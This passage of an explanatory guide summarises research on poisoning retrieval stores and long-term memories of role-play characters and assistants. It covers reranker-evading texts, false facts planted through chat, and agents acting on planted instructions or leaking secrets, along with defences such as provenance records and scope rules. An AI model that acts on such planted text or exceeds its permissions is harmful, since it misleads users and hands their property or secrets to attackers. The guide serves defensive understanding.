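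*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a search that fetched 100 candidates and a reranker that kept five. The researchers trained the reranker only on unpoisoned texts and attached the target question to every candidate before scoring, so that a planted text gained no advantage by containing it. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of the simpler version of CorruptRAG, which fills in a fixed template, fell from 85.8% to 3.0%.

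The researchers then designed an attack to exploit the traits that rerankers score highly. They had a language model write passages that give the false answer in the first sentence, sound like an encyclopedia, add plausible context and stay on topic. Those passages succeeded 63.0% of the time with the reranker in place. An attacker with a copy of the reranker can also find the positions where changing a character most affects the score. Changing about five characters per text raised the success rate to 72.2%.

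With one planted text per question, this stronger version still succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO. The attacker also doesn't need a copy of the exact reranker under attack. On HotpotQA, texts tuned on one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time against that reranker and 65.8% against another.

A reranker is still worth using because it stops careless attacks without any training on malicious examples. But it gives high scores to text that reads like a well-written lorebook entry, and an attacker can write such text. SillyTavern's vector search ranks by cosine similarity alone, so the higher rates without a reranker are a better guide to its users' risk.

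### What the success rates count

A planted note that ranks in the top k has met only the retrieval condition. The three main attack studies also report changed answers, but they define a changed answer differently.

| Attack | Planted texts per question | What counts as success | Rate on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | The false answer appears anywhere in the reply | 88–97% |
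| ToxicRAG (Lu and colleagues) | 1 | A judging model decides that the reply adopts the false answer and that the reply before the attack did not | 86–91% |
| Character-level attack with a reranker in place (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | The false answer appears in the reply's first sentence | 71–86% |

Searching for a string also counts a reply as a success when it mentions the false answer only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues read the replies, GPT-4's success rate fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose from 97% to 98%. The error seems modest for short factual questions, but it could be larger for a talkative innkeeper who mentions the rubble story as a rumour.

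The same attack can also score very differently in different studies. PoisonedRAG with five texts scored 97% in its own study and 72.6% without a reranker in tests by Yang and colleagues, who used a different model, more questions and a stricter definition of success.

### What changes in a character's store

None of these researchers attacked a character, so the consequences for Mira are inferences from how her store differs from a benchmark's.

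Mira's store holds few notes. Only one is about the sealed door, and nothing replaces it if it drops out of the top k, whereas a collection of millions of passages may contain several that give the right answer. A planted note also has few other notes to outrank for a place in the prompt. However, an owner can read all forty notes in an evening, which would be impossible with 2.7 million.

The model also has no outside information about the inn. Its training data may include who runs a well-known company, which could help it reject a false note on that subject, but the sealed door exists only in Mira's lore. An owner can partly offset this by putting the most important facts in the character's permanent description, which no search result can displace. The model would then have both versions, though it might still follow a note that explains why things have changed. A ToxicRAG-style note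 of this kind would be hard to spot in fiction, because cellars flood and harbour masters die in the ordinary course of a story.

The benchmark attacks assume that the attacker can add texts, a realistic assumption where players contribute notes or the lore comes from a fan wiki. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A small fan wiki may well have fewer people watching for bad edits.

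Some differences favour the defender. The attackers in these experiments knew the target question in advance, but Bob can only guess how Alice will phrase hers. His guess does not have to be exact, though. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions before the search, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 87% of the time on Natural Questions. SillyTavern's default query also combines the last two messages, so other talk dilutes the question. None of these studies tested a query mixed with unrelated chat.

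Other attacks do not need a particular question. Xu and colleagues describe several that optimise a planted text against a sample of likely questions about a subject, so that it ranks well for questions the attacker has never seen. Nearly half of the attack papers in their survey cover attacks on unknown future questions or bulk extraction of text, but only two of the defence papers cover protection against such broad attacks.

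A model may adopt planted notes less reliably in role-play. The benchmark questions have short factual answers, while Mira can dodge, joke or lie in character, so a false note is less certain to appear in her next line. The damage is also harder to measure, since Mira may act on the note without ever stating it.

### Filtering what the search returns

The simplest defences look for something odd in the text. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Natural Questions, planted texts had an average perplexity of 55, against 32 for genuine ones, but the two ranges overlapped so much that no cut-off separated them well. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently.

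A more specific filter looks for the join between the retrieval part and the answer part. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, placed three checks between the search and the model:

1. A different embedding model computes new vectors for the retrieved texts and sorts them into three clusters. The program keeps only the largest.
2. The program compares the first 20 tokens of each text with the question and drops the text if they overlap too much.
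3. A language model answers the question without any retrieved text and then checks each text against that answer. The program drops a text only if it strongly contradicts the answer and gives no evidence of a genuine update.

The first two checks together added about 12 milliseconds per question. Against black-box PoisonedRAG with k = 50, they cut the share of replies containing the false answer from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO, and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA.

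Nearly all of that gain comes from the overlap check, which reached 4% on Natural Questions by itself. An attacker can easily evade it by rewording the opening question. The search still placed 4.97 of every 5 reworded texts in its top 50, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time against the first two checks. Adding the third check reduced that to 15% but took another 16–19 seconds per question, a long delay in a conversation with a character.

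The clustering check needs many retrieved texts to work. With k = 5, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time despite the defence, because five texts are too few to form meaningful clusters. The check would do no better in a front end that retrieves three memories per turn. The front end could fetch fifty notes for the filter and pass on only a few, but for a character with forty notes that means filtering the entire store every time.

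### Comparing notes with each other

Another approach is to check whether the retrieved texts agree. RobustRAG processes each passage separately and then combines the results, so one bad passage cannot influence how the model reads the others. TrustRAG uses clustering to find passages with weak support, and can add a check by a language model.

Yang and colleagues tested both defences against their strongest attack on Natural Questions, which succeeded 72.2% of the time with no defence, 69.2% with RobustRAG and 48.0% with TrustRAG. The time per question rose from about 2 seconds to 15 with RobustRAG and 10 with TrustRAG. The defences probably did poorly because planted texts took up most of the five places, so the genuine passages were in the minority.

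Both systems did much better in tests by Bin Munir and colleagues, who used older attacks and retrieved 50 passages. With a well-chosen setting, RobustRAG held PoisonedRAG's success rate to 6.7% on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA, though it needed 31–36 model calls per question. Against reworded texts, TrustRAG with its language-model check did about as well as all three TRIS checks. Each comparison used only 30 questions, too few to settle small differences.

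Voting works poorly for Mira because several notes rarely state the same fact. If one note describes a sealed door and another describes rubble, the vote is tied, and a second false note decides it. Duplicating every true note would restore the majority only until Bob duplicated his false ones.

Checking notes against the model's own knowledge fails for a related reason. Bin Munir and colleagues tried this check, their third, on ten questions about events after the model's training. It abstained on all ten and wrongly removed none of the 50 honest texts. It would presumably also abstain about the cellar, which is harmless but gives no protection. In an alternate history, it might remove a genuine entry on how Napoleon won at Waterloo.

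### Tracing an answer to its source

A program can identify which words in the retrieved texts influence the answer, instead of judging each text on its own. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TRACE, which calculates how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin an answer with a set phrase. If the same influential words appear in several passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with those words as the predicted answer. Words that remain influential across passages trigger an alert, and they often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

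In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. A more sensitive setting took about 1 second per question on two of the models and 9 seconds on a third. RAGForensics, an earlier method that queries a language model about the passages, took 5–17 seconds. It starts only after somebody has noticed a wrong answer, whereas TRACE runs before the model replies. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it suits people who run their own model but not those who rent one through an online service.

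A false-alarm rate of 13% is high for a detector that runs at every turn. If one question in 1,000 retrieves a planted text, the operator would get about 131 false alarms and at most one real alarm per 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step, with further checks before anything is blocked.

The false-alarm rate was higher when clean passages agreed with each other, rising to 39% on 17 searches where at least three supported the correct answer. A carefully written lorebook that mentions the sealed door in several entries could cause false alarms in the same way.

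An attacker can avoid TRACE by planting only one note, a case Chen and colleagues place outside its tested scope. TRACE's balanced setting requires a phrase to stand out in at least four passages, so a search that returns three cannot trigger it. TRACE is therefore least useful against ToxicRAG and the single-text version of the reranker attack.

### Keeping a record of who wrote what

A provenance record shows where each note came from. Of these defences, only provenance does not depend on telling false text from true, which matters when the false text is fluent. Xu and colleagues recommend more work on provenance for this reason, but found few examples. D-RAG decentralises the records and access control so that no single party holds them. Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to the evidence behind it. *Who Taught the Lie?* works backwards from a bad answer and scores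 how much each stored text contributed to it. The survey gives no running costs for any of them.

A much simpler start for a character store could be to save, with each note, the account that added it, the date, and the file or web address it came from. The owner could then review new notes before the search can return them, which is practical at Mira's scale. The extra fields take almost no space, but reviewing notes takes the owner's time, and more of it with every player who contributes.

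The program could also use the record when it searches. For example, it could reserve one of its k places for notes that the owner has approved, so that Bob could never fill them all. The true note about the sealed door would then reach the prompt however many notes Bob planted, provided it was the best match among the approved ones. Even with the true note in the prompt, Mira might still repeat the rubble story. No one has measured how well this would work.

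Knowing where a note came from does not establish that it is true. A trusted contributor can lie or lose control of an account, and a valid signature proves only who signed the note. Imported notes are also harder to trace, because a program that scrapes a fan wiki records the wiki's address but not who edited the page, unless it also saves the page's edit history.

The record is most useful after an attack, when the operator can use it to find and delete everything Bob added. This does not remove the replies in which Mira has already repeated the rubble story. If the program has saved those replies as memories, it has recorded Mira as their author, so a search for Bob's additions will miss them.

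## Planting false memories through conversation

The programs behind many characters save notes on their conversations, so Bob can get a false note into Mira's store without permission to edit it. He tells her something untrue in a chat, and the program saves it as a note. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

Programs write notes on a chat because months of conversation won't fit in the prompt. After a session, or once the history reaches a set length, a language model summarises the transcript or extracts facts from it. The program stores the result and retrieves it in later sessions. The SillyTavern add-on OpenVault is one program that does this.

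The experiments in this section used assistants that read email, files and web pages. None used role-play characters or summaries of group chats, so the consequences for Mira are inferences from the shared mechanism.

### Writing, storing and retrieving a memory

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, describe the cycle with two equations. When session t begins with a message x_t, the program searches the memory left by the previous session:

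c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

The retrieved text c_t goes into the prompt. When the session ends, the program updates the memory:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here τ_t is the record of the session, including the user's messages, the model's replies and anything the model read through a tool. The retrieval step ρ may be a similarity search. The write step U produces the updated store M_t. It usually involves another call to a language model, which may create new notes or merge and rewrite old ones.

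Summarizing a conversation for storage can remove the record of who made a claim. A group chat transcript has a name in front of every line, but a summary may contain only statements. At the next session, the retrieval system picks notes by relevance, and the model reads them as things the character knows. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

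A summary can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a company that develops AI memory, describe a test called PASB in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. In the test, a user made a claim in one session and researchers questioned the agent in a new one. Some of the stored notes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

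Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which text reaches long-term memory:

1. A text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
2. The system prompt tells the model to save anything relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
3. The program condenses the history when it reaches a limit or the session ends.
4. The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

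Character memories probably depend mostly on the second and third channels. Bob doesn't need to give a command in either, because the program already searches for things to save.

### Bob gives away Alice's room

Suppose Alice rents a room at Mira's inn. While Alice is away, Bob joins the group chat as a guest. He tells Mira that Alice has given up the room and that he has come for her belongings. Mira says she is sorry to lose a good lodger.

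1. **Write.** The session ends, and the summariser reduces forty messages to three sentences. One of them states that Alice has given up her room and that Bob will collect her belongings. It does not mention that Bob was the only source.
2. **Store.** The program computes an embedding of the summary and saves it as one of Mira's memories.
3. **Retrieve.** A week later, Alice asks Mira for her key. The note concerns Alice and her room, so it matches the question well.
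4. **Act.** Mira tells Alice that the room is no longer hers. If the game lets Mira transfer items, she may already have given Bob everything in it.

The summariser wrote a short, clear sentence about Alice, so Bob did not have to craft text that would rank highly in a search. Mira's polite reply also helped him, because it made the transcript look as though two speakers agreed.

Bob may not even be lying. He could be joking, or confusing Alice with another lodger, and the summary would come out the same.

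### How often agents store and use planted text

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases, to measure memory poisoning. Each case hides one text in material that an agent reads during an ordinary task, such as an email or a file. They ran the cases on two assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. After each task they inspected the agent's memory, and a judging model decided whether any entry carried the attacker's instruction. On average, the instruction reached memory in 50.46% of attempts. They call this the attack success rate, but it counts only writes to memory.

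The second measure, the retrieval success rate, covers only the attacks that reached memory. In an average of 41.05% of those, the agent's behaviour in a later session reflected the planted instruction.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | Written to memory (OpenClaw / HERMES) | Used later, if written (OpenClaw / HERMES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An order to remember something | 18% / 43% | 44% / 86% |
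| Conditional command | An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 68% / 76% | 14% / 93% |
| Repetition before a summary | The same claim several times, so that it seems important | 45% / 85% | 11% / 70% |
| Plausible fact | A false statement of the kind the agent normally saves | 8% / 65% | 6% / 42% |
| False precedent | A made-up record of a past success | 32% / 73% | 12% / 35% |
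| Poisoned procedure | A task with a harmful step that the agent saves as a skill | Not applicable / 58% | Not applicable / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives a chance of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES that a planted text changes later behaviour. The headline averages do not show this difference. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search. A front end that retrieves memories at every turn is closer to HERMES.

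Bob's remark is a plausible fact, and the two assistants differ most on facts of that type. A companion meant to remember whatever people mention in passing has the kind of permissive saving policy that made HERMES vulnerable.

Bob may also have an advantage over the attackers in MPBench, because his words arrive as ordinary chat. In many cases, Dash and colleagues labelled the planted text as external data and told the agent not to trust it. They excluded attackers who take part in the conversation or share a memory store with the victim, so they did not measure any such advantage.

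### A planted memory over many sessions

For MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues planted one text in something the agent read in one session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks for the rest of the run. In the main test, with GPT-5.6-Luna, four of the five memory systems they compared stored some form of the text in at least 97% of runs, and the fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61%. The systems retrieved it for 33–90% of later tasks, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal on only 8–21% of them. Refining the text for each memory system raised this range to 9–46%.

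One traced run used Letta, which keeps a small "core" memory in every prompt and searches a larger archive. In session 1, the agent read a refined text telling it to send a certain email, and Letta stored the instruction in both places. Just before session 20, the same core block was still at the top of the memories supplied to the agent, without having to match a search. If a companion app keeps a permanent profile of each user, a false statement in that profile could last in the same way.

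A planted memory can also enter the prompt through a link from a harmless one. Memora, another of the five systems, stores short facts and links them to the longer episodes they came from. In one run, its search returned 12 facts, and the system then added seven linked episodes. The poisoned episode was not among the search results, but it entered the prompt because a harmless fact was linked to it. A safety check on the search results alone would have missed it. In Mira's case, a true note that Alice likes the room above the stables could bring back the whole conversation in which Bob gave that room away.

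Planted memories also multiply. If Mira tells Alice that the room is gone, the next summary may record that exchange as a second note. With the refined texts, 63% of the sessions in which the A-MEM system retrieved poisoned entries included at least one that the original write had not created or changed. Deleting only the first note would have left these later entries in place.

A long, harmless history weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues loaded each memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation before planting anything. The agent then pursued the attacker's goal on at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, 45% of runs still included at least one affected task. A character that has just met Alice is probably easier to mislead about her than one that has known her for a year.

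### Polite lies and invented successes

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested disguised emails and calendar invitations on five memory systems with four models. Their attack, GhostWriter, got its text into memory about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time.

Torres and colleagues wrote each attack as a firm instruction, then reworded it as a polite request or false statement. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injections flagged 85% of the instructions but only 6% of the reworded versions. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of either kind. The reworded versions were much less effective at getting agents to exceed their permissions, because the agents treated them as optional.

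*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) gave a data-analysis agent a document containing code that built a memory store of 110 records of past tasks. Ten of the records falsely described unsafe shortcuts as proven successes. Over 12 test questions, those ten supplied 23 of the 48 records retrieved, and they would stay in the store until somebody removed them. The test was small and measured only retrieval, not how often the agent would copy the shortcuts. The attack also relied on the agent running code from a document, which a character usually cannot do.

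The role-play equivalent would be an invented scene in which Mira handed a lodger's belongings to a friend and everyone was grateful. She might then treat this as normal practice at the inn. But planted precedents may influence her less than planted facts. In the GhostWriter tests, the agent that stored past attempts as examples was the hardest to influence, acting on 28–63% of planted memories depending on the model.

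### Why a filter on a single prompt misses the attack

A prompt-injection filter checks whether a text is an attempt to take control of the model now. Bob's remark is not such an attempt, and nothing goes wrong during his session, when nobody asks for the key. When Alice asks an innocent question a week later, the harmful text looks like one of Mira's own memories. Lin and colleagues point out that a detector limited to one turn cannot observe both the planting of the text and its later effect.

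Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection defences on MPBench. PromptArmor, the best of them, detected 84% of attacks with an obvious signal, such as an explicit command, but only 42.5% of those without one. Adapting it to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate from 67.7% to 61.6%. Some planted texts can be distinguished from honest ones only by who wrote them and what they are being used for.

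### Recording who said what

The simplest fix is to name the speaker in the note, so Mira remembers that Bob *said* Alice had given up her room. The program should take the name from the account that sent the message. Otherwise Bob could type a line that looks as though Alice wrote it.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement for every memory m in the store:

src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

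The first condition is that the memory has a known source. The second is that the source had permission to write the memory at the time it was written, t_w(m). A program can meet the first condition and fail the second, for example by correctly recording that Bob made a claim he had no right to make.

A model can still act on a false memory that has been labelled as doubtful. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared labelling doubtful memories as mere reports with keeping them out of the prompt. With labels, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time on GPT-5.6-terra and 19.6% on the older GPT-4o-mini. Withholding the memories reduced those rates to 2.6% and 6.2%, so labels alone protect users of weaker models less well.

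Srivastava and He propose that an agent should cryptographically sign the experiences it has successfully completed and ignore unsigned ones. They did not test the idea. Signing could block records inserted from outside, but it would do little to stop Bob, because Mira's own summariser wrote the false note and would presumably sign it.

### Approval before a note is saved

A service could hold any new note about Alice until she approves it. This would stop Bob, but it would also interrupt Alice and reveal parts of the plot that she is not supposed to know yet. None of the experiments measured how well people review such notes.

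Torres and colleagues tested automatic approval in a defence called AM-Sentry. Its middle setting calculates a danger score

V = t × (1 − o)

where t is the type of memory, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and o is how trustworthy the source is. The program rejects a note if V reaches 0.6. A plain fact always scores 0, even from a complete stranger. If the judging model treated Bob's claim as a useful fact, this setting would save it.

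The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. It let through about 15% of planted memories on three of the models but 77% on the small Llama 3.1 8B. A further check at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% on the three stronger models and about 20% on Llama. In the A-Mem system, ordinary answers got only slightly worse, with a drop of up to 0.04 in a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1.

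These results may overstate how well the defence works, because the attackers did not know about it. The checklist also includes whether a claim can be verified, which is hard to apply in fiction, where most of what a character remembers has no outside evidence.

### Limiting what each source can establish

SAFE-Mem lets the program store Bob's claim but restricts what Mira can use it for. Li and colleagues give each claim a kind, an authority and a scope. The kinds, from weakest to strongest, are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A description only reports what somebody said, while an attribute is a fact about a person that the agent can rely on.

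Authority is the strongest kind that a source can establish. A web page can establish only a description. The agent's own user can establish anything up to a permission, and another person in the conversation can establish an attribute. Scope limits this further, since people's words have authority only over themselves. If κ(c) is the kind of claim c and α(c) its authority, its usable level is the lower of the two:

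λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

Before searching, the program works out what kind of claim the request needs and whom it concerns. It considers only claims whose level is high enough. Their scope must also include that person, unless a description is enough.

When Alice asks whether she still has her room, Mira, the innkeeper, needs a fact about Alice. The program accepts Bob's word only for facts about himself, so it leaves out his claim about the room. If Alice asks what Bob said about the room, a record of his words is enough, and Mira can tell her. This suits fiction better than deleting the note, because an innkeeper should be able to pass on gossip and remember who lied to her.

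Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench with four models. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory, so their rates are not comparable with the 50.46% for writes. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 10.9–49.8% of the time, depending on the model, and SAFE-Mem reduced this to 1.5–6.2%. Attackers who rewrote their texts to exploit its design raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

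A rival defence that withheld everything derived from outside sources did about as well as SAFE-Mem against attacks, with 0.5–2.7% succeeding. But with that defence, the agent correctly recalled only 2–10% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 83–86% with SAFE-Mem.

The test closest to Mira's situation used a medical-records assistant whose users shared one memory. One user planted memories that made the assistant look up the wrong patient for another user. Under SAFE-Mem, the assistant drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but a final check before running the code blocked all of it. Without the scope rule, 44.4% of the attacks ran. The check covers only tool calls, so it could stop Mira from transferring Alice's belongings but not from telling Alice that her room is gone.

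SAFE-Mem made 18–20% more model calls than an unprotected memory. On LongMemEval, a test of recall over long chat histories, it raised overall accuracy from 45.2% to 58.2%. However, it did worse on two types of question that a companion app needs to answer well. Accuracy fell from 39.1% to 33.1% on questions that draw on several sessions, and from 33.3% to 16.7% on questions about preferences, although there were only 30 of those.

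The rules also leave some gaps. A false fact that requires no special authority, such as a report that the harbour has burned down, can still reach Mira as something Bob said. The program can misidentify whom a request concerns. If Bob has a full account and asks for "the things in room four", it may treat the request as being about Bob. His earlier claim would then be within scope, and Mira could hand over Alice's property. A game could prevent this with a fixed rule that only the owner can release an item.

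### Expiry and rollback

Expiry deletes memories after a set time, but none of these studies measured its effect on poisoning. The right time is hard to choose because Bob's lie does its damage within a week, while Alice expects Mira to remember her for months. Some systems keep memories that are recent or often used, and Lin and colleagues warn that this can preserve planted notes while legitimate ones disappear. The program may also save a note with a new date each time Mira repeats the story about the room, so the expiry time would have to be counted from Bob's original remark.

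Rollback restores the memory from a copy made before the attack. Lin and colleagues add that the program must then reapply any deletions and permission changes made since that copy, or it could bring back a note that Alice has deleted. Rollback also erases everything true that Mira has learned since, and it doesn't return property that she has already given to Bob.

A more precise repair deletes Bob's remark and every memory derived from it, which is possible only if the program recorded which messages went into each summary. How much else is lost depends heavily on how many messages each summary covers. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that deletes in this way, on ten long conversations. When the program had summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories, and the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it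 had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. If Mira's program summarises a few turns at a time, its owner can remove Bob's lie and keep most of her other memories of the evening.

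## Characters that reveal facts they should not know

True notes can cause trouble too, not just false ones like Bob's lie about Alice's room. Suppose Bob tells the harbour master in private that he plans to report Mira for smuggling. If the program keeps one memory for the whole story, it may retrieve that conversation when Alice next asks about the harbour, and Mira will talk about a plan she has no way of knowing about.

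The program can leave Bob's plan out of Mira's prompt, and she will play her part better without it. Her smuggling has to stay in the prompt, because she must know about it to conceal it. A program can therefore prevent a character from leaking facts she never learned, but whether she keeps her own secrets depends largely on the model.

### A small test of a guarded secret

In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a game character would reveal a secret like Mira's. The character, John, was a nobleman in a medieval town, and his system prompt included an instruction never to reveal that he had once belonged to a group called the Shadow Council. The researchers wrote 30 lines for a player to say to him. Some asked him outright, some tried to win his trust, and some ordered him to ignore his instructions. The researchers judged three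 of the replies to be leaks.

That is a rate of 10%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. All the replies came from one small model with 3.8 billion parameters, compressed to run on an ordinary computer. Each line started a fresh conversation, so the player could never press John after an evasive reply.

Two of the three leaks are doubtful. In the clearest case, the player asked John whom he really worked for, and he said that he sought the Shadow Council's knowledge for the good of all. In one of the doubtful cases, he exclaimed "I can't believe you were part of the Shadow Council!", which accuses the player. In the other, he said he had heard whispers about the council, as any townsman might have. Shiomi and colleagues did not try the same lines on a John with no secret, so we don't know how often he would have mentioned the council anyway. The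 test shows that a small model may hint at a secret despite an explicit order not to, but it gives little evidence of how often characters do so.

### Paired scenes and net use

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) measured leaks of facts that a character never learned. (Psychologists use "curse of knowledge" to mean the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less.) To account for guessing, each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in one hidden fact, which names an object and a place.

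In one pair of scenes, Alex speaks out of the character's earshot, saying in one scene that a glove is in the church and in the other that a broom is in the stairwell. Each prompt contains Alex's words and a flag stating that the character could not hear them. A companion then asks what the character learned. A character who respects the flag can only guess, and the guess is equally likely to fit either scene.

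Zhang scores each reply as

D = I(target) − I(foil)

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) is defined the same way for the object and place from the twin. Zhang reports the average of D over all replies as the net use, in percentage points.

Suppose a model writes ten replies to each scene in the pair. In the glove scene, eight replies name the glove or the church and one names the broom or the stairwell, so the average score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. In the broom scene, seven replies name the broom or the stairwell and two name the glove or the church, so the average score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Net use is the average of these two scores, 0.6, or 60 points. A model that always suggested looking in the church would score 1 in the glove scene and −1 in the broom scene, for a net use of zero.

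These numbers are invented, but the scenes are real, and Qwen3.5-9B leaked information in both. In one, its character said, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church." In the other, the character repeated the details about the broom and the stairwell. The model's net use was therefore 100 points. When Zhang separately asked the same model whether the character had heard Alex, it correctly answered no both times.

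A program scored the replies by searching them for a fixed list of objects, places and synonyms. Its scores matched those of human readers on 773 of 782 replies, so scoring mistakes are unlikely to explain the results.

### How much 11 open-weight models leaked

Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each had at most 40 billion parameters. The characters were present while someone spoke in a language they did not know or in English too quiet for them to hear. Net use was 66.7 points for the unknown languages and 72.2 points for the unheard speech, and every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden object or place.

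Characters used the secret even when the companion did not ask for it. For speech in an unknown language, net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 points when the companion asked what to do next.

A second experiment used invented characters and added two more kinds of hidden event. Net use was 74.7 points for speech the character did not hear, 35.6 for languages it did not know, 60.6 for actions it could not see and 72.0 for private messages between other people. Private messages are the closest match to Bob's talk with the harbour master.

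Leaked facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other moved their choices by 49–63 points. A guard in a stealth game could therefore walk straight to a hiding place without saying how they knew, and a check of the dialogue alone would miss it.

The leaks also persisted. After four neutral exchanges, with the event still in the conversation, net use in the same four models was 51–71 points. The recent chat history in a front end can likewise keep a hidden event in the prompt.

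### Models leak facts they identify as inaccessible

Zhang tested whether the models had misread the scenes by asking each one, outside the role-play, what the character could hear and understand. For unknown languages, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in 87–100% of scenes. Net use was 68.4 points in the scenes where the models answered correctly, about the same as in all scenes.

Some leaks occur because the model misreads what the character can hear or understand. GLM-4.7-Flash's answers had the character understanding the foreign speech in every scene, while Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the flag for unheard speech. But in some replies the character denies understanding the speech and then reveals part of it, as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." A developer therefore cannot vet a model by asking it what the character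 knows, since a correct answer does not predict what the character will say in the game.

Larger models were not safer. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for unknown languages rose from 13.9 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 82.7 points in the 9-billion-parameter model. The smallest models may be worse at finding and using the hidden fact.

Zhang suggests that the habit comes from fiction, where authors often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what a character failed to notice. In another experiment, Zhang told models to write the character's line as the scene's author. Leakage was 76 and 81 points for the two boundaries, compared with 82 and 87 in ordinary role-play. The similar results fit this explanation, but Zhang examined only what the models wrote, not how they produced it.

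Stating the limits of a character's knowledge more clearly helped somewhat. A sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points on average, but net use remained at 39–69 points in six models. A general rule that characters know only what they could perceive and understand lowered it by about 20 points, but also lowered how often characters repeated things they were entitled to know by 9 points.

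Letting models reason before replying rarely made a difference. Across seven open-weight models, reasoning did not reduce leaks of foreign speech. Leaks of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, but nearly all of that drop came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

### Proprietary models and the format of the prompt

Most of the commercial models leaked far less. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in each of the four conditions Zhang gave them. At worst, Claude Opus 5.5 leaked 5.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked 9.0. All five repeated about 99% of what their characters were allowed to know, so they did not avoid leaks by refusing to answer. These results came from the direct question about what somebody had said, which drew the most leaks from the open-weight models.

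Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, leaking 26.0 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 35.8 when a flag explicitly marked the speech as not understood. Zhang had set the commercial models to their lowest reasoning level. At a high level, Sonnet's leakage for speech in an unknown language fell from 26.0 points to 3.0. Size alone does not explain the gap between commercial and open-weight models, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71.2 points for foreign speech and 78.3 for unheard speech.

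A model that scores well in one prompt format may not score well in another. Zhang noticed that two open-weight models leaked much less in the second experiment than in the first, and swapped parts of the prompts to find out why. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. The layout had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 9 to 68 points when only the character's description changed.

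Swapping the main instructions, description, layout and question together raised the average for open-weight models from 64 to 97 points. The same change raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four commercial models stayed at or below 1.

This matters for people who swap character cards, because every new card brings a new description and often new main instructions. Alice could test Mira thoroughly, then import a different innkeeper and lose the protection without changing the model or any rule about secrets. She would have to repeat the test with each card, or use a method that does not rely on the model to withhold secrets.

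### What each filter removes

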